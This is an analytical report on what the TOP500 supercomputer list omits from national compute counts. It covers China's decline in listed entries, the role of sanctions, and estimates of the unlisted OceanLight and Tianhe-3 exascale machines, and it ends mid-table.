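# Unlisted, withdrawn and classified supercomputers: what the TOP500 leaves out of national compute counts

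## What the TOP500 measures and how it is used to count national compute

The TOP500 lists the 500 fastest supercomputers for which somebody has submitted a benchmark result. A supercomputer has thousands of processors connected by a fast network so that they can all work on a single problem. The organisers publish a new edition every June at a conference in Germany and every November at one in the United States. The first edition came out in June 1993, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) describes it as "an exercise for a small conference in Germany".

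People often estimate a country's computing power by adding up its TOP500 entries, because they have no better source. This total leaves out a lot. Some of the largest Chinese machines never appeared on the list, governments run machines whose size they keep secret, and AI companies own clusters that never ran the benchmark. To judge how much is missing, readers need to know what the list records and how machines get onto it.

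### How a machine gets on the list

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their score on one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations. The score is the machine's speed in floating-point operations per second (flop/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. A petaflop/s (PF) is a million billion of these operations per second, and an exaflop/s (EF) is a billion billion.

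The submission rules of TOP500 (2026) fix the method, which is LU factorization with partial pivoting. The program splits the table of coefficients into two triangular tables, one with only zeros above the diagonal and the other with only zeros below it. It swaps rows as it goes, so that it never divides by a needlessly small number. Simple substitution then solves the two triangular systems. For n equations the work comes to about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that by the running time t gives the speed:

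Rmax ≈ (2/3)n³ / t

Rmax is the best speed the machine reached. For example, the TOP500 entry for a new machine at the National Supercomputing Centre Singapore, ranked 47th in November 2026, lists n = 5,117,440 and an Rmax of 66.40 PF. Solving a system of that size takes about two thirds of n cubed, or 8.9 × 10¹⁹, operations, which is about 22 minutes of work at that speed. The table of coefficients alone fills around 210 terabytes of memory.

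The list also gives Rpeak, the calculated speed the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. The Singapore machine's Rpeak is 105.98 PF, and its Rmax is 63% of that. The ratio varies a lot between machines, so ranking by Rpeak instead of Rmax can change which machine comes first. LineShine, the Chinese machine in Shenzhen that has led the list since June 2026, has an Rmax of 2.198 EF against 1.809 EF for El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. However, the table in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives El Capitan the higher Rpeak, 2.821 EF against 2.736 EF.

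Either the owner or the manufacturer can submit a machine. The submission form covers the manufacturer and model, the customer, the location, the year of installation, the field of use, the processors and the memory. The HPL result goes to Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who keeps the record of Linpack scores. The published entry shows the number of processor cores, Rmax, Rpeak and usually the power draw, but Eagle, a Microsoft cloud machine in seventh place, has no power figure.

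Participation in the TOP500 is voluntary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 AI systems, names this as one of the list's main limitations because it leads to "significant gaps in reporting".

The TOP500's organisers check entries only lightly. Submitters agree that their information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The organisers compare different sources, then draw a random sample from the 500 systems and ask whoever supplied the data to put them in touch with the site. The rules do not give the sample size. The organisers may also verify an HPL result independently. They reject machines assembled only to run the benchmark and machines that are not general-purpose. Systems at a manufacturer's own sites can make up no more than 5% of its total installed performance. Prometeus GmbH, which operates the list, may remove any entry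 without giving a reason.

All of this concerns whether submitted figures are true, not whether every machine fast enough for the list was submitted. Apart from an invitation to write in about new or outdated entries, the rules contain no procedure for finding machines that nobody submitted. That is reasonable enough, because the organisers set out to track trends in high-performance computing and provide statistics on its market, not to take a census of each country's machines.

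### Why the ranking misstates AI capacity

Even for listed machines, HPL does not measure what AI developers need, because of differences in number formats. FP64, or double precision, stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three. Pilz and colleagues compare the difference to writing the same sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as "$15 billion".

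HPL requires FP64 (64-bit) arithmetic throughout. Many physical simulations need that much precision because rounding errors can build up over a long calculation, but neural networks can use far less precise numbers. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers trained AI models mostly in 32-bit formats until the 2010s, switched to 16 bits late in that decade, and now seem to be moving to 8. Less precise numbers take up less memory and need less circuitry to multiply, so chip designers added units that only multiply matrices in low precision. FP64 and low-precision speeds used to rise together, but low-precision speeds have pulled far ahead since those units were introduced.

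Eagle and Fugaku, a Japanese machine at the RIKEN research institute, illustrate this. Eagle runs on Nvidia H100 chips, which Nvidia designed for AI, while Fugaku has only ordinary processors. The table gives their speeds in PF. The 8-bit figures come from Pilz and colleagues.

| | Eagle | Fugaku | Eagle ÷ Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rmax (FP64, measured) | 561 | 442 | 1.3 |
| Rpeak (FP64, theoretical) | 847 | 537 | 1.6 |
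| 8-bit (theoretical) | 29,000 | 4,300 | 6.7 |

The two machines rank seventh and ninth in the world on HPL, but Eagle is almost seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic. Fugaku's 8-bit speed is eight times its Rpeak, as expected of a processor that fits eight 8-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number and has no other speedup at low precision. Eagle's is 34 times its Rpeak. The 8-bit figures are theoretical, and a real training run would fall short of them on both machines, but ordinary inefficiency seems unlikely to close the nearly sevenfold gap.

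The ratio of 8-bit to FP64 performance is even higher on newer chips. Lux, an American machine with over 4,000 AMD chips, entered the November 2026 list in 14th place. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists its performance as 317 PF in FP64 and 20 EF in 8-bit arithmetic, a ratio of 63.

The organisers also publish results for HPL-MxP, a benchmark that comes closer to AI arithmetic (MxP stands for mixed precision). It uses the same kind of problem as HPL, but the machine does most of the arithmetic in a low-precision format and then refines the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. HPL's rules forbid this method. The ranking on HPL-MxP differs from the one on HPL. El Capitan reaches 16.7 EF on HPL-MxP, more than twice LineShine's 7.92 EF, because LineShine has no accelerator chips and gains only a factor of 3.6 over its HPL score.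 CHIE-4, from the Japanese company SoftBank, gains a factor of 24.4. Fugaku is more than three times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL, but CHIE-4 is faster on HPL-MxP, at 3.3 EF to Fugaku's 2.0 EF.

HPL-MxP would be a better measure of AI performance than HPL, though still an imperfect one because it tests equation solving rather than model training. But few owners run it, as Pilz and colleagues note, so nobody can calculate a national total from its results.

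### From a ranking to a national account

A country's share of TOP500 compute is the combined Rmax of the listed machines it hosts, divided by the total for the list. The November 2026 total was 19.57 EF, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026), and a machine needed 2.857 PF to make the list. The United States had 163 systems and China had 18, which put China seventh by system count, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

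Many accounts count systems instead of adding up their performance, which can give a very different picture. China's 18 machines are 3.6% of the list, yet one of them, LineShine, supplies 11% of the list's total performance. In a count, LineShine is equal to a machine at the bottom of the list that is nearly 800 times slower. In November 2019, CDRinfo reported, China had 227 systems and the United States 118, but the American machines were larger on average and held 37.8% of the performance. Counting also makes blocs with many mid-sized centres look stronger. *TOP500 June 2026* (hpc.ipb.ac.rs, 2026) counted about 154 European systems, including the United Kingdom's, and described Europe as "nearing the US", which had 162.

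Popular rankings treat TOP500 totals as measures of national computing power. A graphic on the site Voronoi, based on the November 2024 list, gave the United States a combined 6.5 EF from 172 systems and called Italy "a global leader in computing power". Italy's position depends heavily on one company, the energy firm Eni. In June 2026 Eni had two machines in the top ten, HPC6 and HPC7, with a combined 1.05 EF, more than 5% of the list's total performance. If Eni had kept its results private, as many companies do, Italy would have ranked much lower with the same hardware.

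Some authors go further and divide by the size of the economy. The blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* sets each country's total from the November 2025 list against a forecast of its GDP by the International Monetary Fund. Written out, an index of this kind is

(country's Rmax ÷ list's total Rmax) / (country's GDP ÷ world GDP)

A value of 1 means that a country's share of the listed performance matches its share of the world economy. According to the post, the list assigns each machine to the country that hosts it, wherever its users are. This affects every national total but matters most in Europe, where many countries jointly pay for EuroHPC supercomputers. GDP is measured better than computing performance, and dividing by it corrects for a country's size but not for machines missing from the list.

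An unlisted machine distorts every country's share of the list, because it is missing from the total as well as from its own country's figure. Suppose a country has listed performance L and unlisted performance U, and the list adds up to T. The country's published share is L/T when it should be (L + U)/(T + U), and every other country's share is too high by a factor of (T + U)/T. When LineShine entered the list in June 2026, the total rose to 18.73 EF, of which LineShine contributed 2.198 EF. This made every other country's share about 12% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

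National shares on the list are also misleading for AI. Japan and Germany ranked second and third by number of systems in June 2026, with 44 and 41. But in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled, which measures the performance of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the United States holds about 75% of the total and China 15%, while Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom "now play marginal roles". The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but its coverage would have to be very uneven across countries for Japan and Germany to rank second and third in a complete count.

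In their commentary on the November 2026 list, the TOP500's organisers estimate that five large American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, 2026). The list had just 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number on record "by a wide margin". Anyone who used it to gauge national computing would have concluded that construction had nearly stopped, even though the largest build-out of computing hardware ever was under way.

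### Why a machine can be absent

An unlisted system is one that is fast enough for the TOP500 but not on it. Systems can be unlisted for different reasons, and the reason determines what evidence an outsider might find.

The most common omission is probably a machine whose owner never ran HPL, or ran it and did not submit the result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* describes the list as the machines that "happened to submit" results. Pilz and colleagues explain that a cloud company would not bother because the benchmark takes machine and engineer time that could go to paying work. The Singapore example suggests that the scoring run is short and that most of this time goes into preparation. Such machines are often not secret, and companies sometimes announce them in promotional posts with a chip count, from which others can estimate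 the speed.

Classified supercomputers vary in how much about them is secret. El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Much of its work is secret, but its speed is public and it ranks second in the world. Sierra, another Livermore system, was also classified, and the laboratory ran a smaller unclassified counterpart, Lassen, which ranked tenth in November 2019. A machine whose existence is secret has no entry and no press release, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs such as budgets, buildings and electricity use.

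The rules themselves shut out a few machines, such as those of a manufacturer that has reached its 5% cap.

The remaining case is withdrawal, in which an owner or a whole country stops submitting machines. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several machines of about an exaflop/s but no longer took part. Machines already on the list stay there until faster new entries push them off the bottom. The speed needed to get in rose by a third, from 2.13 PF in June 2024 to 2.857 PF in November 2026. A country that submits nothing new therefore gradually drops out of the count, while its older machines may still be running and its newer ones go unrecorded.

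## How China's entries on the list fell from 228 to 18

In November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 machines on the list, almost twice as many as the United States. In November 2026 it had 18. The number fell because owners and manufacturers mostly stopped submitting new Chinese machines and the old entries dropped out as other countries submitted faster ones, not because China scrapped its supercomputers. The 2019 count was also misleading, because most of the 228 were commercial server clusters, not scientific machines.

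### The count, list by list

China's share of the list had grown quickly. In June 2017 the United States led China by 169 systems to 160, but six months later China led by 202 to 143, according to IIT Guwahati's *Top HPC List For The Month of November*. Xinhua (2018) reported 206 Chinese systems in June 2018 and 227 that November. The count peaked in November 2019. The press release from TOP500 (2019) lists 227 Chinese systems, while the summary page from TOP500 (2019) gives China 45.6% of the list, or 228 systems. A late correction is the most likely reason for the difference.

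The decline was slow at first. China still had 212 systems in November 2020. In June 2021 it had 186, fewer than the organisers had expected, and insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021) quotes them as saying that there "hasn't been much definitive proof of why this is happening". The count fell to 173 in June 2022, as the South China Morning Post reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, and to 162 in November 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Exaflop Machine Frontier Keeps Top Spot* (2022).

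In June 2023 China fell to 134 systems and the United States overtook it. IREG Observatory, which follows international rankings, thought it unclear whether China had really declined or whether the fall came from the way TOP500 collects data. Data Center Dynamics counted 63 Chinese systems in November 2024, and the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen (2025) counted 40 a year later.

| List | China | United States | Source |
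|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 160 | 169 | IIT Guwahati |
| November 2017 | 202 | 143 | IIT Guwahati |
| June 2018 | 206 | – | Xinhua |
| November 2018 | 227 | 109 | TOP500 |
| June 2019 | 219 | – | TOP500 |
| November 2019 | 228 | 117 | TOP500 |
| November 2020 | 212 | – | insideHPC |
| June 2021 | 186 | 123 | TOP500 |
| November 2021 | 173 | 150 | TOP500 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 | South China Morning Post |
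| November 2022 | 162 | 126 | TOP500 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 | IREG Observatory |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 | Data Center Dynamics |
| November 2025 | 40 | – | Elektroniktidningen |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 | hpc.ipb.ac.rs |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | Xinhua |

The American count also fell by 24 between the November 2021 and June 2022 lists, so a single large drop is not evidence that a country has withdrawn. But the American count recovered, while China's never rose again after 2019.

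### How old entries drop out

The rising entry threshold removes old machines from the list even if they are still running. It rose from 1.14 PF in November 2019 to 2.857 PF in November 2026, so a machine that entered with 2 PF in 2019 would have dropped out by June 2024.

Most Chinese machines were close to the threshold in November 2019. China's 228 machines then held 32.3% of the list's 1.65 EF, or about 533 PF. Two of them, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi at 93.0 PF and Tianhe-2A in Guangzhou at 61.4 PF, supplied 154 PF, so the other 226 averaged about 1.7 PF each. The equivalent average for the United States, excluding its two largest machines, was 3.2 PF. A rising threshold was therefore bound to remove Chinese machines first unless somebody replaced them.

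Even machines well up the list sank quickly. In June 2021, two Chinese machines with 2.87 PF each ranked 147th and 148th on the TOP500. In November 2026, that speed would have been just enough for the last few places.

The latest list has 27 new systems, so 27 old ones must have left. At least 13 of those were Chinese, because China's total fell by 12 despite at least one new entry, a China Telecom cloud system described by the Russian site ServerNews. China therefore accounted for about half of the departures, though it had held only 6% of the places. This fits a group of old machines near the bottom of the list being pushed off by newer systems. Some owners may also have retired their machines, and the totals cannot separate the two causes.

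### What the 228 machines were

HPCwire (2019) wrote that the majority of China's 227 or 228 systems, so at least 114, were "web-scale/cloud systems", meaning clusters of ordinary servers at internet companies and other businesses. It does not give an exact count, which would be hard to establish because many of these entries do not name their owners. For example, three Lenovo-built Chinese machines on the June 2021 list are listed under "Service Provider T", "Service Provider K" and "Financial Services P".

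Judging by the published figures, nobody seems to have designed these machines for scientific computing. In a simulation that spans thousands of processors, the processors constantly exchange intermediate results, so scientific machines usually have special fast networks. The three Lenovo machines use ordinary Ethernet and reach only 45–51% of their theoretical speed on HPL. A machine at Central South University, one place above Service Provider K's on the list, has a faster InfiniBand network and reaches 61%. Dividing the core counts by the number of cores per chip also shows that the machines of Service Provider T and Service Provider K, which use different chips, each contain exactly 3,600 processors. With the same round number of processors, each looks more like a block taken from a larger fleet of servers than a machine sized for a scientific purpose.

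A vendor can multiply its entries by submitting parts of a fleet as separate machines. Suppose a cloud company owns identical servers with a combined HPL speed of 10 PF. In November 2019 its supplier could have entered them as one machine of 10 PF or as eight machines of 1.25 PF, each fast enough to make the list. The country's total performance would be the same either way, but the split would give it eight entries instead of one. Three years later HPCwire described Lenovo's cloud entries as "creatively carved up to maximize total listings". Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, accepted that not all of the list's systems do scientific work and suggested looking at the top 100 or 200 for a better idea of the real supercomputers.

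The vendors did this outside China as well. The Chinese vendors Lenovo, Sugon and Inspur supplied 310 of the 500 machines on the November 2019 list. China hosted 228 machines, so at least 82 of the 310 were in other countries. This is probably why Ireland, with 14 systems, ranked above the United Kingdom, with 11.

The count therefore overstated China's scientific capacity in 2019 and understates it in 2026. China's share of performance was a slightly better measure, because dividing a fleet into blocks does not change its total speed, but that share still included web servers listed as supercomputers.

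### When China stopped submitting

Published accounts date the withdrawal to 2017, 2019, 2021, 2022 or 2023. They disagree mainly because they refer to different events.

The earliest date comes from insideHPC, which wrote that China had not taken part since 2017. That is clearly wrong as the date of a general halt, since China's count rose by 42 in the second half of 2017 and stayed above 200 for three more years. But new Chinese flagships did stop appearing on the list around then. TaihuLight entered the list in 2016 and led it until June 2018, and Tianhe-2A was upgraded in 2017. No Chinese machine of comparable rank followed until LineShine in 2026.

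China's last large batch of entries came in November 2019. The machine in last place on that list had ranked 399th six months earlier, so about 100 machines had dropped off. China's total still rose by nine. If Chinese machines left in proportion to their numbers, 44 of them dropped off and more than 50 new ones joined. The November 2020 list had the fewest new machines since the project began in 1993, according to TOP500 (2020). The loss of the large Chinese batches probably contributed, although the pandemic may also have delayed installations.

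China's number of entries first fell sharply in 2021, from 212 to 186. insideHPC dates China's first exascale supercomputer, one capable of at least one exaflop/s, to the same year. No Chinese machine that fast appeared on the list. In June 2022 Dongarra told the South China Morning Post that the TOP500 had received no benchmark runs from OceanLight and Tianhe-3, two exascale machines known from research papers.

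The same month, a Chinese scientist involved in the project told the newspaper anonymously that submissions had "halted indefinitely". *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* makes clear that the scientist meant submissions by China's supercomputing research institutions. The remark shows that the institutions had stopped by June 2022, but not when. The halt did not apply to everyone. HPCwire found two new Chinese systems on the November 2022 list, both made by Lenovo, and insideHPC (2022) described the halt as affecting the country's "leading systems".

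Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) presented LineShine as China's return after three years, which implies a departure in 2023. The only matching event in the counts is that the United States overtook China in June 2023. China's research institutions had already stopped submitting systems by then.

The evidence indicates that China's last new flagship before the gap dates from 2016–17, that its last large batch of entries came in November 2019, and that its research institutions stopped submitting some time before June 2022. They most likely stopped by 2021, when China had an exascale machine that it could have submitted.

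### The Entity List

Most explanations of the withdrawal involve the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. An American company needs a licence to ship controlled goods to an organisation on it, and the Department normally refuses licences for supercomputing organisations. Suppliers elsewhere may also need a licence if their products contain enough American technology.

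In June 2019 the Department added five Chinese organisations: Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, the chip designer Higon (also spelled Hygon) and two related chip companies in Chengdu. In its notice, the Department described Sugon and the Wuxi institute as leading China's exascale development. It said that the institute belonged to a research unit of the People's Liberation Army and that Sugon had acknowledged military uses of its computers.

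In April 2021 the Department added seven more organisations to the Entity List: the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The Department said they built supercomputers used by China's military, in its military modernisation or in programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Shenzhen centre, which hosts LineShine, has been on the Entity List since then. The two rounds add up to the "at least 12" Chinese supercomputing entities that the South China Morning Post mentioned in 2022.

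In February 2015 the Department had already added the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2A, and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List, because it believed their machines were used for work on nuclear explosives. China still submitted TaihuLight to the TOP500 the following year.

### Sanctions, instructions or indifference

The common view is that China hides its machines to avoid more sanctions. insideHPC calls this "the consensus theory", and the scientist who spoke to the South China Morning Post blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. Elektroniktidningen writes that China presented record-breaking computers, the United States blacklisted their suppliers, and China stopped reporting. The theory makes sense because a TOP500 entry shows who built the machine and which processors, accelerators and network it uses,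 which would help officials decide whom to sanction next.

The timing fits less well. Chinese owners kept submitting machines after the 2015 round, and the last large batch of entries came five months after the June 2019 round, on a list where Sugon itself had 71 systems. Organisations already on the Entity List also have less to fear from publicity than others, but their suppliers may be the ones most at risk. A factory that makes chips for a blacklisted centre could lose access to foreign equipment if its role became known. LineShine fits this reading. A blacklisted centre published the machine's speed, but Engadget's *China takes back top spot in latest supercomputer ranking* notes that the developers did not reveal who manufactured its processors.

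Another possibility is that the government told institutions not to submit. In 2022 Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear whether it had, because some universities were still sending in data. The best evidence for an instruction came four years later, when Engadget, citing the New York Times, reported that government restrictions had often kept Chinese supercomputer designs secret, but that LineShine's designers felt free to submit because the machine had no public funding.

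A restriction on publicly funded machines would explain why a few commercial systems from Lenovo and China Telecom still appeared while the national centres submitted nothing. It would also fit The Next Platform's November 2025 report that China's national laboratories boycott the list even if they run the benchmark. But nobody has published the text of such an order, and the New York Times account describes what one team of designers believed they could do. Such an order would not rule out the sanctions theory, since the government may have issued it for fear of sanctions.

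The drop seems to have had a cause specific to China, because Lenovo nearly stopped submitting systems there while it continued to submit them abroad. It supplied 27 of the 41 new systems in November 2022, only two of which were in China. Chinese companies may have had little to gain from a listing, since preparing an HPL run takes time and brings no scientific prestige to a company with a fleet of web servers. But vendors gained from having many entries, and Lenovo had the same commercial motive at home and abroad. Zhou also thought that withdrawing would hurt Chinese supercomputer companies by reducing transparency and the pressure to compete.

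Scientists quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in 2021 gave a different account. They expected the industry to "get back on track" once China solved its problems with semiconductor manufacturing, which implies that China was building fewer machines. American export controls may well have contributed, especially since most of China's listed systems ran on American processors. Intel supplied the processors for 94.8% of the whole list in November 2019. But a shortage cannot explain why China left out exascale machines that it had already built.

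The flagships are most likely missing from the list because the government restricted disclosure in response to sanctions. The reason the commercial entries stopped is less clear. Their owners may have been following the same policy, or they may have decided on their own to avoid attention.

### China's own TOP100

The Chinese Society of Computer Science also publishes a ranking of China's 100 fastest supercomputers. The machines on the 2023 edition had a combined HPL speed of 1.398 EF, and those on the 2024 edition 1.406 EF, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. Neither edition includes an exascale machine. The table shows the five fastest machines on the 2024 edition.

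| Rank | Description | Rmax (PF) | Rpeak (PF) | Cores | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymous, many-core processors | 487.94 | 620 | 15,974,400 | 2023 |
| 2 | Anonymous, CPUs and GPUs | 208.26 | 390 | 460,000 | 2022 |
| 3 | Anonymous, CPUs and GPUs | 125.04 | 240 | 285,000 | 2021 |
| 4 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93.02 | 125.44 | 10,649,600 | 2016 |
| 5 | Anonymous, CPUs and GPUs | 87.04 | 160 | 190,000 | 2021 |

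China kept the top three machines on its domestic list off the TOP500, where every Chinese machine in November 2024 was below 100 PF, according to Data Center Dynamics. Together the three have 821 PF, more than half of the domestic list's total, and the fastest would have ranked fifth in the world at the time. The domestic list does not name their owners and gives little detail about their hardware. Tom's Hardware suggests that this secrecy may be meant to protect the suppliers, and mentions speculation that the machines use foreign chips obtained through grey channels.

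The fastest machine's core count suggests that it uses a Chinese chip instead. TaihuLight has 40,960 processors with 260 cores each. Dividing the anonymous machine's 15,974,400 cores by 40,960 gives exactly 390, the number of cores in the Sunway chip that succeeded TaihuLight's. This match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the machine is probably a Sunway system with as many processors as TaihuLight. There is no similar clue for the CPU and GPU machines.

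Reports disagree about whether the 2024 edition lists any new systems. Tom's Hardware and Data Center Dynamics found none, and Tom's Hardware attributes the rise of 8 PF to minor upgrades. insideHPC found two small new entries, at 13th and 57th place, with theoretical speeds of 7.9 PF and 3.2 PF, which together could account for most of the increase. Even so, two small systems would be very little for a year's construction in a country with China's resources, and the domestic ranking evidently leaves out a great deal. LineShine, which appeared two years later, was over 50% faster than all 100 machines in the 2024 edition combined.

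## OceanLight and Tianhe-3, two exascale machines known from research papers

China's domestic ranking also leaves out the country's two exascale machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3. OceanLight, which most papers call the new Sunway supercomputer, succeeded TaihuLight at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi. Tianhe-3 is the successor to Tianhe-2A. China has not published an HPL result for either machine, but scientists who used them have described the hardware in research papers. These descriptions allow a fairly close estimate of OceanLight's speed and a less precise one for Tianhe-3.

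### How the machines became known

China made its exascale plans public. In 2018 Chinese state media reported three finished exascale prototypes, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. One came from the Wuxi centre, one from the National Supercomputing Center of Tianjin, and one from the company Sugon, for the centre in Shenzhen. TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* describes the specification Depei Qian of Beihang University gave in a talk. An exascale system needed a peak of one exaflop/s, at least 10 petabytes of memory and at least 30 billion operations per second per watt. Because the target was peak speed, a Chinese machine could qualify as exascale without reaching one exaflop/s on HPL.

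In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that two finished machines had each passed one exaflop/s on HPL that March, a month before the Wuxi centre went on the Entity List. The site had first heard of the results in April from a contact at a Chinese facility, who was unhappy that so much engineering work would get no recognition abroad.

The first detailed papers came out around SC21, the American supercomputing conference of November 2021, which awards the Gordon Bell Prize for outstanding achievement in high-performance computing. Entrants compete on the scale and speed of their programs, so they usually state how many processors they used and how they measured performance. Three of the six nominated entries used OceanLight, including the winner, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *2021 Gordon Bell Prize goes to Chinese researchers' exascale-powered quantum supremacy challenge*.

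David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave figures for both machines in a talk at the same conference. Parts of his presentation reached the press through a Twitter post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*.

### Estimating OceanLight's speed

A machine's peak speed, or Rpeak, is its number of processors times the peak speed of each. If a program ran on N processors, the machine has at least N, so the largest published run gives a minimum for Rpeak.

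The prize-winning program simulated a quantum computer. In 2019 Google had its Sycamore quantum processor sample the output of a random circuit in 200 seconds, and estimated that the American supercomputer Summit would need 10,000 years to do the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, split the simulation of a larger circuit into about a billion independent pieces so that it could run on a whole supercomputer at once. They used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, 41,932,800 in all. They also simulated Sycamore's circuit in 304 seconds, but they acknowledge in an appendix that this was an easier task than Google's, and write that their main goal was to show a program running on more than 40 million cores.

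Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer*, used slightly more of the machine, 108,960 processors. HPCG solves a system of equations in which most coefficients are zero, so it mainly tests how fast processors fetch data from memory. OceanLight reached 5.91 PF on it, about 0.4% of its peak, compared with 0.3% for TaihuLight. This speed is of little use for estimating HPL performance, but the processor count is the highest in any of these papers.

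The next step is the peak speed of one processor, the SW26010-Pro. It has six groups of 64 compute cores, 384 in all, and one management core per group. According to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, each compute core in TaihuLight does 8 double-precision operations per clock cycle. The slides by Zhu and colleagues show that the new chip's vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, are twice as wide, so its cores should do 16. Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, gives the clock rate as 2.25 GHz. In teraflop/s (TF), or thousandths of a petaflop/s, the peak is therefore

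384 cores × 16 operations × 2.25 GHz = 13.824 TF

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the same figure. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* gives a slightly higher one, 14.03 TF, probably because it includes the six management cores. If each does 16 operations per cycle, as on TaihuLight, they add about 0.2 TF.

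Multiplying by the number of processors gives the minimum for Rpeak:

Rpeak ≥ 108,960 × 13.824 TF ≈ 1.51 EF

The management cores would raise this to 1.53 EF.

Estimating Rmax also requires assuming what share of its peak speed OceanLight reaches on HPL. TaihuLight reached 74.16%, which would give OceanLight an Rmax of 1.12 EF. The other large machines in Dongarra's comparison range from 65% for Frontier to 81% for Fugaku and LineShine, which would put OceanLight between 0.98 and 1.22 EF. The anonymous machine at the top of China's 2024 domestic list may be a better guide, because it probably uses the same 390-core processor. Its 79% would give OceanLight 1.19 EF. An Rmax of 1.1 to 1.2 EF therefore seems most likely. That would be at least two and a half times the speed of Fugaku, which led the TOP500 in November 2021.

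A later benchmark supports the hardware figures. Semiconductor Engineering's *TopG500 Frontier Still On Top, Sunway Formally Reappears At SC23* (2023) describes a paper in which Rongfen Lin and colleagues reached 5.048 EF on HPL-MxP with 107,520 processors, 85% of the theoretical FP16 speed. The flame paper lists an FP16 peak of 55.296 TF per processor, which gives 5.95 EF for 107,520 processors, and 85% of that is 5.05 EF. The figures are therefore consistent, although they may all come from the same processor documentation.

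OceanLight may also be larger than any published run. The Next Platform assumed that it has 1,024 processors per cabinet, like TaihuLight, which would put 107,520 processors in 105 cabinets. The site's hunches for the full machine were 120 cabinets, for 1.72 EF, or 160, for just under 2.3 EF. The run by Zhu and colleagues would not have fitted into 105 cabinets, so the machine must be at least slightly bigger than that. Its memory is weak evidence against a much bigger machine. Each processor has 96 GB, which comes to 10.5 petabytes for 108,960 processors, just above the 10 petabytes in the official specification. Designers aiming for that minimum would not have needed 160 cabinets.

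### Tianhe-3 and the MT-3000

Much less is public about Tianhe-3. In *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the ageing of steel in nuclear reactors on four Chinese supercomputers, including both exascale machines. They write that Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes and a double-precision peak of 1.6 EF. Each node has one MT-3000 processor with 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, and a peak of up to 11.5 TF.

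These figures do not fit together:

110,000 × 11.5 TF ≈ 1.27 EF

A peak of 1.6 EF would take about 139,000 such processors. "More than 110,000" could include that number but would be an odd way to describe it. The processors might also run faster in Tianhe-3 than the 11.5 TF figure implies, or one of the three numbers may be wrong. The paper supports no estimate more precise than a range of 1.27 to 1.6 EF.

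*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) reports that a prototype with MT-3000 processors had a peak of 12 PF and reached 80% of it on HPL. At 11.5 TF each, that is only about a thousand processors, and a machine a hundred times larger may be less efficient. Tianhe-3's peak range gives an Rmax of 1.01 to 1.28 EF at 80% efficiency and 0.94 to 1.19 EF at TaihuLight's 74%, so Tianhe-3 may fall just short of one exaflop/s on HPL.

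The evidence for Tianhe-3 is also weaker than for OceanLight. Han and colleagues used at most 8,192 of its nodes, which have a combined peak of 94 PF. Their run shows that a large MT-3000 machine exists, but readers have to trust their description of its full size, and none of them lists an affiliation with the Tianjin centre. One reason to trust the description is that their total for OceanLight, 107,520 processors, matches the number that other teams have used at once, although they used only 16,384 themselves.

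### Where the published figures came from

The table compares these estimates with the published figures.

| Machine | Source | Peak (EF) | HPL (EF) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | The Next Platform, October 2021 | 1.3 | 1.05 | Anonymous source |
| OceanLight | Kahaner, November 2021 | 1.3 | 1.05 | Conference talk |
| OceanLight | Han and colleagues, 2026 | 1.5 | – | Users' description |
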